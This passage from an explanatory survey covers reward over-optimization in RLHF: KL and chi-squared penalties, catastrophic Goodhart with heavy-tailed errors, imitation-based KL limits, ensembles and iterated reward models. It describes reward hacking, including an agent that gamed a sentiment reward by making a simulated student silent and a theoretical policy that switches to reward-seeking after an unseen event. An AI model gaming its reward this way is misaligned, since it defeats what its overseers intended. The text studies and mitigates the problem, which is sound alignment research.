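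Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and the better one is always chosen, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula overstates the change because most of the n samples are duplicates. If no answer has a probability above m, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)m, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and m = 10⁻⁹. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be far off for short ones.

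Policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can differ in how much they have been optimized. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The bound σ√(2 KL) assumes normally distributed rewards, for which extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that with a heavy-tailed error, some policies have both an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

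Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Under the base model, it exceeds 10⁸ once in 10¹⁶ answers. A new policy raises that probability to 0.0001 and otherwise behaves like the base model. The average proxy reward rises by at least 0.0001 × 10⁸ = 10,000, while the KL divergence is

0.0001 log(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁶) + 0.9999 log 0.9999 ≈ 0.003.

With a more extreme threshold, the same gain in proxy reward requires a smaller KL divergence. The table compares this error with a light-tailed one that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. In each row, the proxy reward increases by at least 10,000.

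| Threshold t | Probability moved beyond t | KL, tail 1/t² | KL, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.01 | 0.22 | about 10,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.003 | about 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | about 10,000 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely changes, because the policy is so close to the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The harm in this example is that training barely improves the true reward, even though the proxy reward rises enormously.

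No choice of β prevents this failure when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail. The exponential solution requires a finite normalizer Z, which is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, and with such a tail that average is infinite for every β. The regularized objective then has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that policies with tiny KL are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training might find others that do improve the true reward.

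Best-of-n sampling cannot exploit the tail of the error distribution as efficiently, because it only chooses among answers it has sampled. If every error is at least 1 and the probability that an error exceeds t is 1/t², the largest error among 1,000 samples is about 56 on average.

### Light tails help if errors are independent

If the error is independent of the true reward and Z is finite, the weight exp(reward/β) splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. The policy therefore shifts toward high true reward exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, but its KL divergence is larger. If the true reward and the error are both normal with the same variance, the policy gains about 71% (1/√2) as much true reward for a given KL as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed errors and an unbounded true reward, the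 true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This argument requires the error to be fully independent of true quality, not just to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from an answer in that range with a large positive error as from an answer whose true quality is above 6. Selecting for very high scores therefore never raises average quality above 1.

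Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result when Starling scored random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

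Gao and colleagues still saw over-optimization, so heavy tails are probably not its main cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, so that the answers it overrates most are often bad. If so, even light tails do not make the KL penalty safe.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong way to measure how far a reward model can be trusted. Suppose its mean squared error is ε² on answers from the base model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of its error under another policy π is at most

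ε √(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ_y π(y)²/ref(y) − 1.

The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the base model. It uses the ratio π/ref, while KL uses its logarithm, so χ² grows much faster when a policy favors answers that are rare under the base model.

Suppose the reward model is perfect except for one answer, which it overrates by 1. The base model gives that answer one time in a million. If π gives it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats, but χ² is about 10,000. The bound gives 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which matches the average error under π.

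Huang and colleagues subtract β(χ²/2 + KL) from the reward. The KL part keeps every probability positive, which allows a training method like DPO. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log(π/ref) in the DPO loss with π/ref + log(π/ref) and clips extreme values. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make an answer up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the mixed penalty, the limit is about 9 times.

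In one of their examples, a safe answer has a true reward of 0.5, two rare answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and a fourth answer has a true reward of 0. The base model gives the safe answer half the time, each rare answer with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and the fourth answer otherwise. About one time in seven, neither rare answer appears in the data, so a reward model may confuse the two. The table shows the results of using each penalty with this mistaken reward model for n = 1,000. The base model's average true reward is 0.25.

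| β | Chance of the overrated answer, KL | True reward, KL | Chance of the overrated answer, mixed | True reward, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 0.8% | 0.496 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.497 |
| 0.15 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |

The KL penalty works fairly well here with a well-chosen β, but a β one third as large is disastrous. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works for DPO. They prove that if rewards are bounded and the model can represent the optimum, χPO with a suitable β competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers the same mixed penalty for data that include ratings.

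Chi-squared also detects the heavy-tailed policy with a KL of 0.003, because its χ² is about 100 million. But the Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires a finite mean squared error, which an error with a 1/t² tail does not have. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the expected reward finite for tails like exp(−√t), which are heavy but lighter than any power of t. In their experiments, these penalties also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

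A stronger penalty can restrict optimization too much when the proxy is informative. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose among sampled answers using a penalty between KL and chi-squared that they adjust for each prompt. The penalty is closer to KL when few answers score near the maximum and closer to chi-squared when many do. The method outperformed fixed selection rules on math, multiple-choice and preference tests.

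### When the base model is only an imitation

Penalizing KL divergence from the base model also assumes that staying close to that model is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base model is a learned imitation of people, and that a policy close to the imitation is not necessarily close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but an imitator trained on the person's behavior gives it a probability of 1% because the data don't rule it out. The divergence that training reduces, KL(person ‖ imitator), is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person. If the policy raises the action's probability to 10%, its KL from the imitator is still only 0.14 nats.

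Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose prior covers every computable pattern of behavior and gives simpler patterns more weight. For each pattern that fits the data, there is another that is identical until some new event occurs and then switches to reward-seeking behavior. If describing the switch takes k extra bits, the second pattern has 2⁻ᵏ times the prior weight of the first. Past data cannot distinguish the two because the event has never happened. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most k log 2 nats, however long it continues afterward. For k = 30, the bound is about 21 nats.

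More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The KL penalty is too weak here because the imitator is properly uncertain, unlike the overconfident clones in robot control, which made the penalty too strong in unfamiliar states.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which silence was a likely continuation under the base model. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than the agent's 89% of the time, and 85% of the time when the limit was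 10 nats.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy behave in a way that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher is persistently silent in even that share of real conversations. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty replies was at least as large, so a low KL per token is not reassuring. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

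As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person being imitated. These probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the agent asks that person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, limiting the agent's KL divergence from this imitator also limits its KL divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for large models.

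### Bounded rewards, ensembles and updated reward models

Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards span a range of R, then by Pinsker's inequality a policy's average reward differs from the base model's by at most R√(KL/2). At a KL of 0.003 this is about 0.04R, and a bounded true reward can fall by no more than the same fraction of its own range. At 2 nats, however, the limit equals the whole range, so it gives no protection at the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in the teaching experiment. That experiment and the example with two rare answers both used rewards between 0 and 1, and both went wrong. Clipping rewards to bound them can also discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses.

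Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by using the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but not when they all overrate the same answers. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

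Collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers addresses the problem more directly, because it makes the reward model accurate where the policy now is. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, applying the PPO formula to each round gives a total gain of

d(a − b log d + b log k),

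which is b d log k more than a single round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed in simulations with a gold model that over-optimization shrinks with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds and did not eliminate the problem.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the penalties during training. A language model periodically examines the policy's answers and describes undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favor, and a judge then penalizes those habits in every answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. With the evolving penalties, training could continue longer and the benchmark results improved. The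 method kept its advantage even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the discovered habits.
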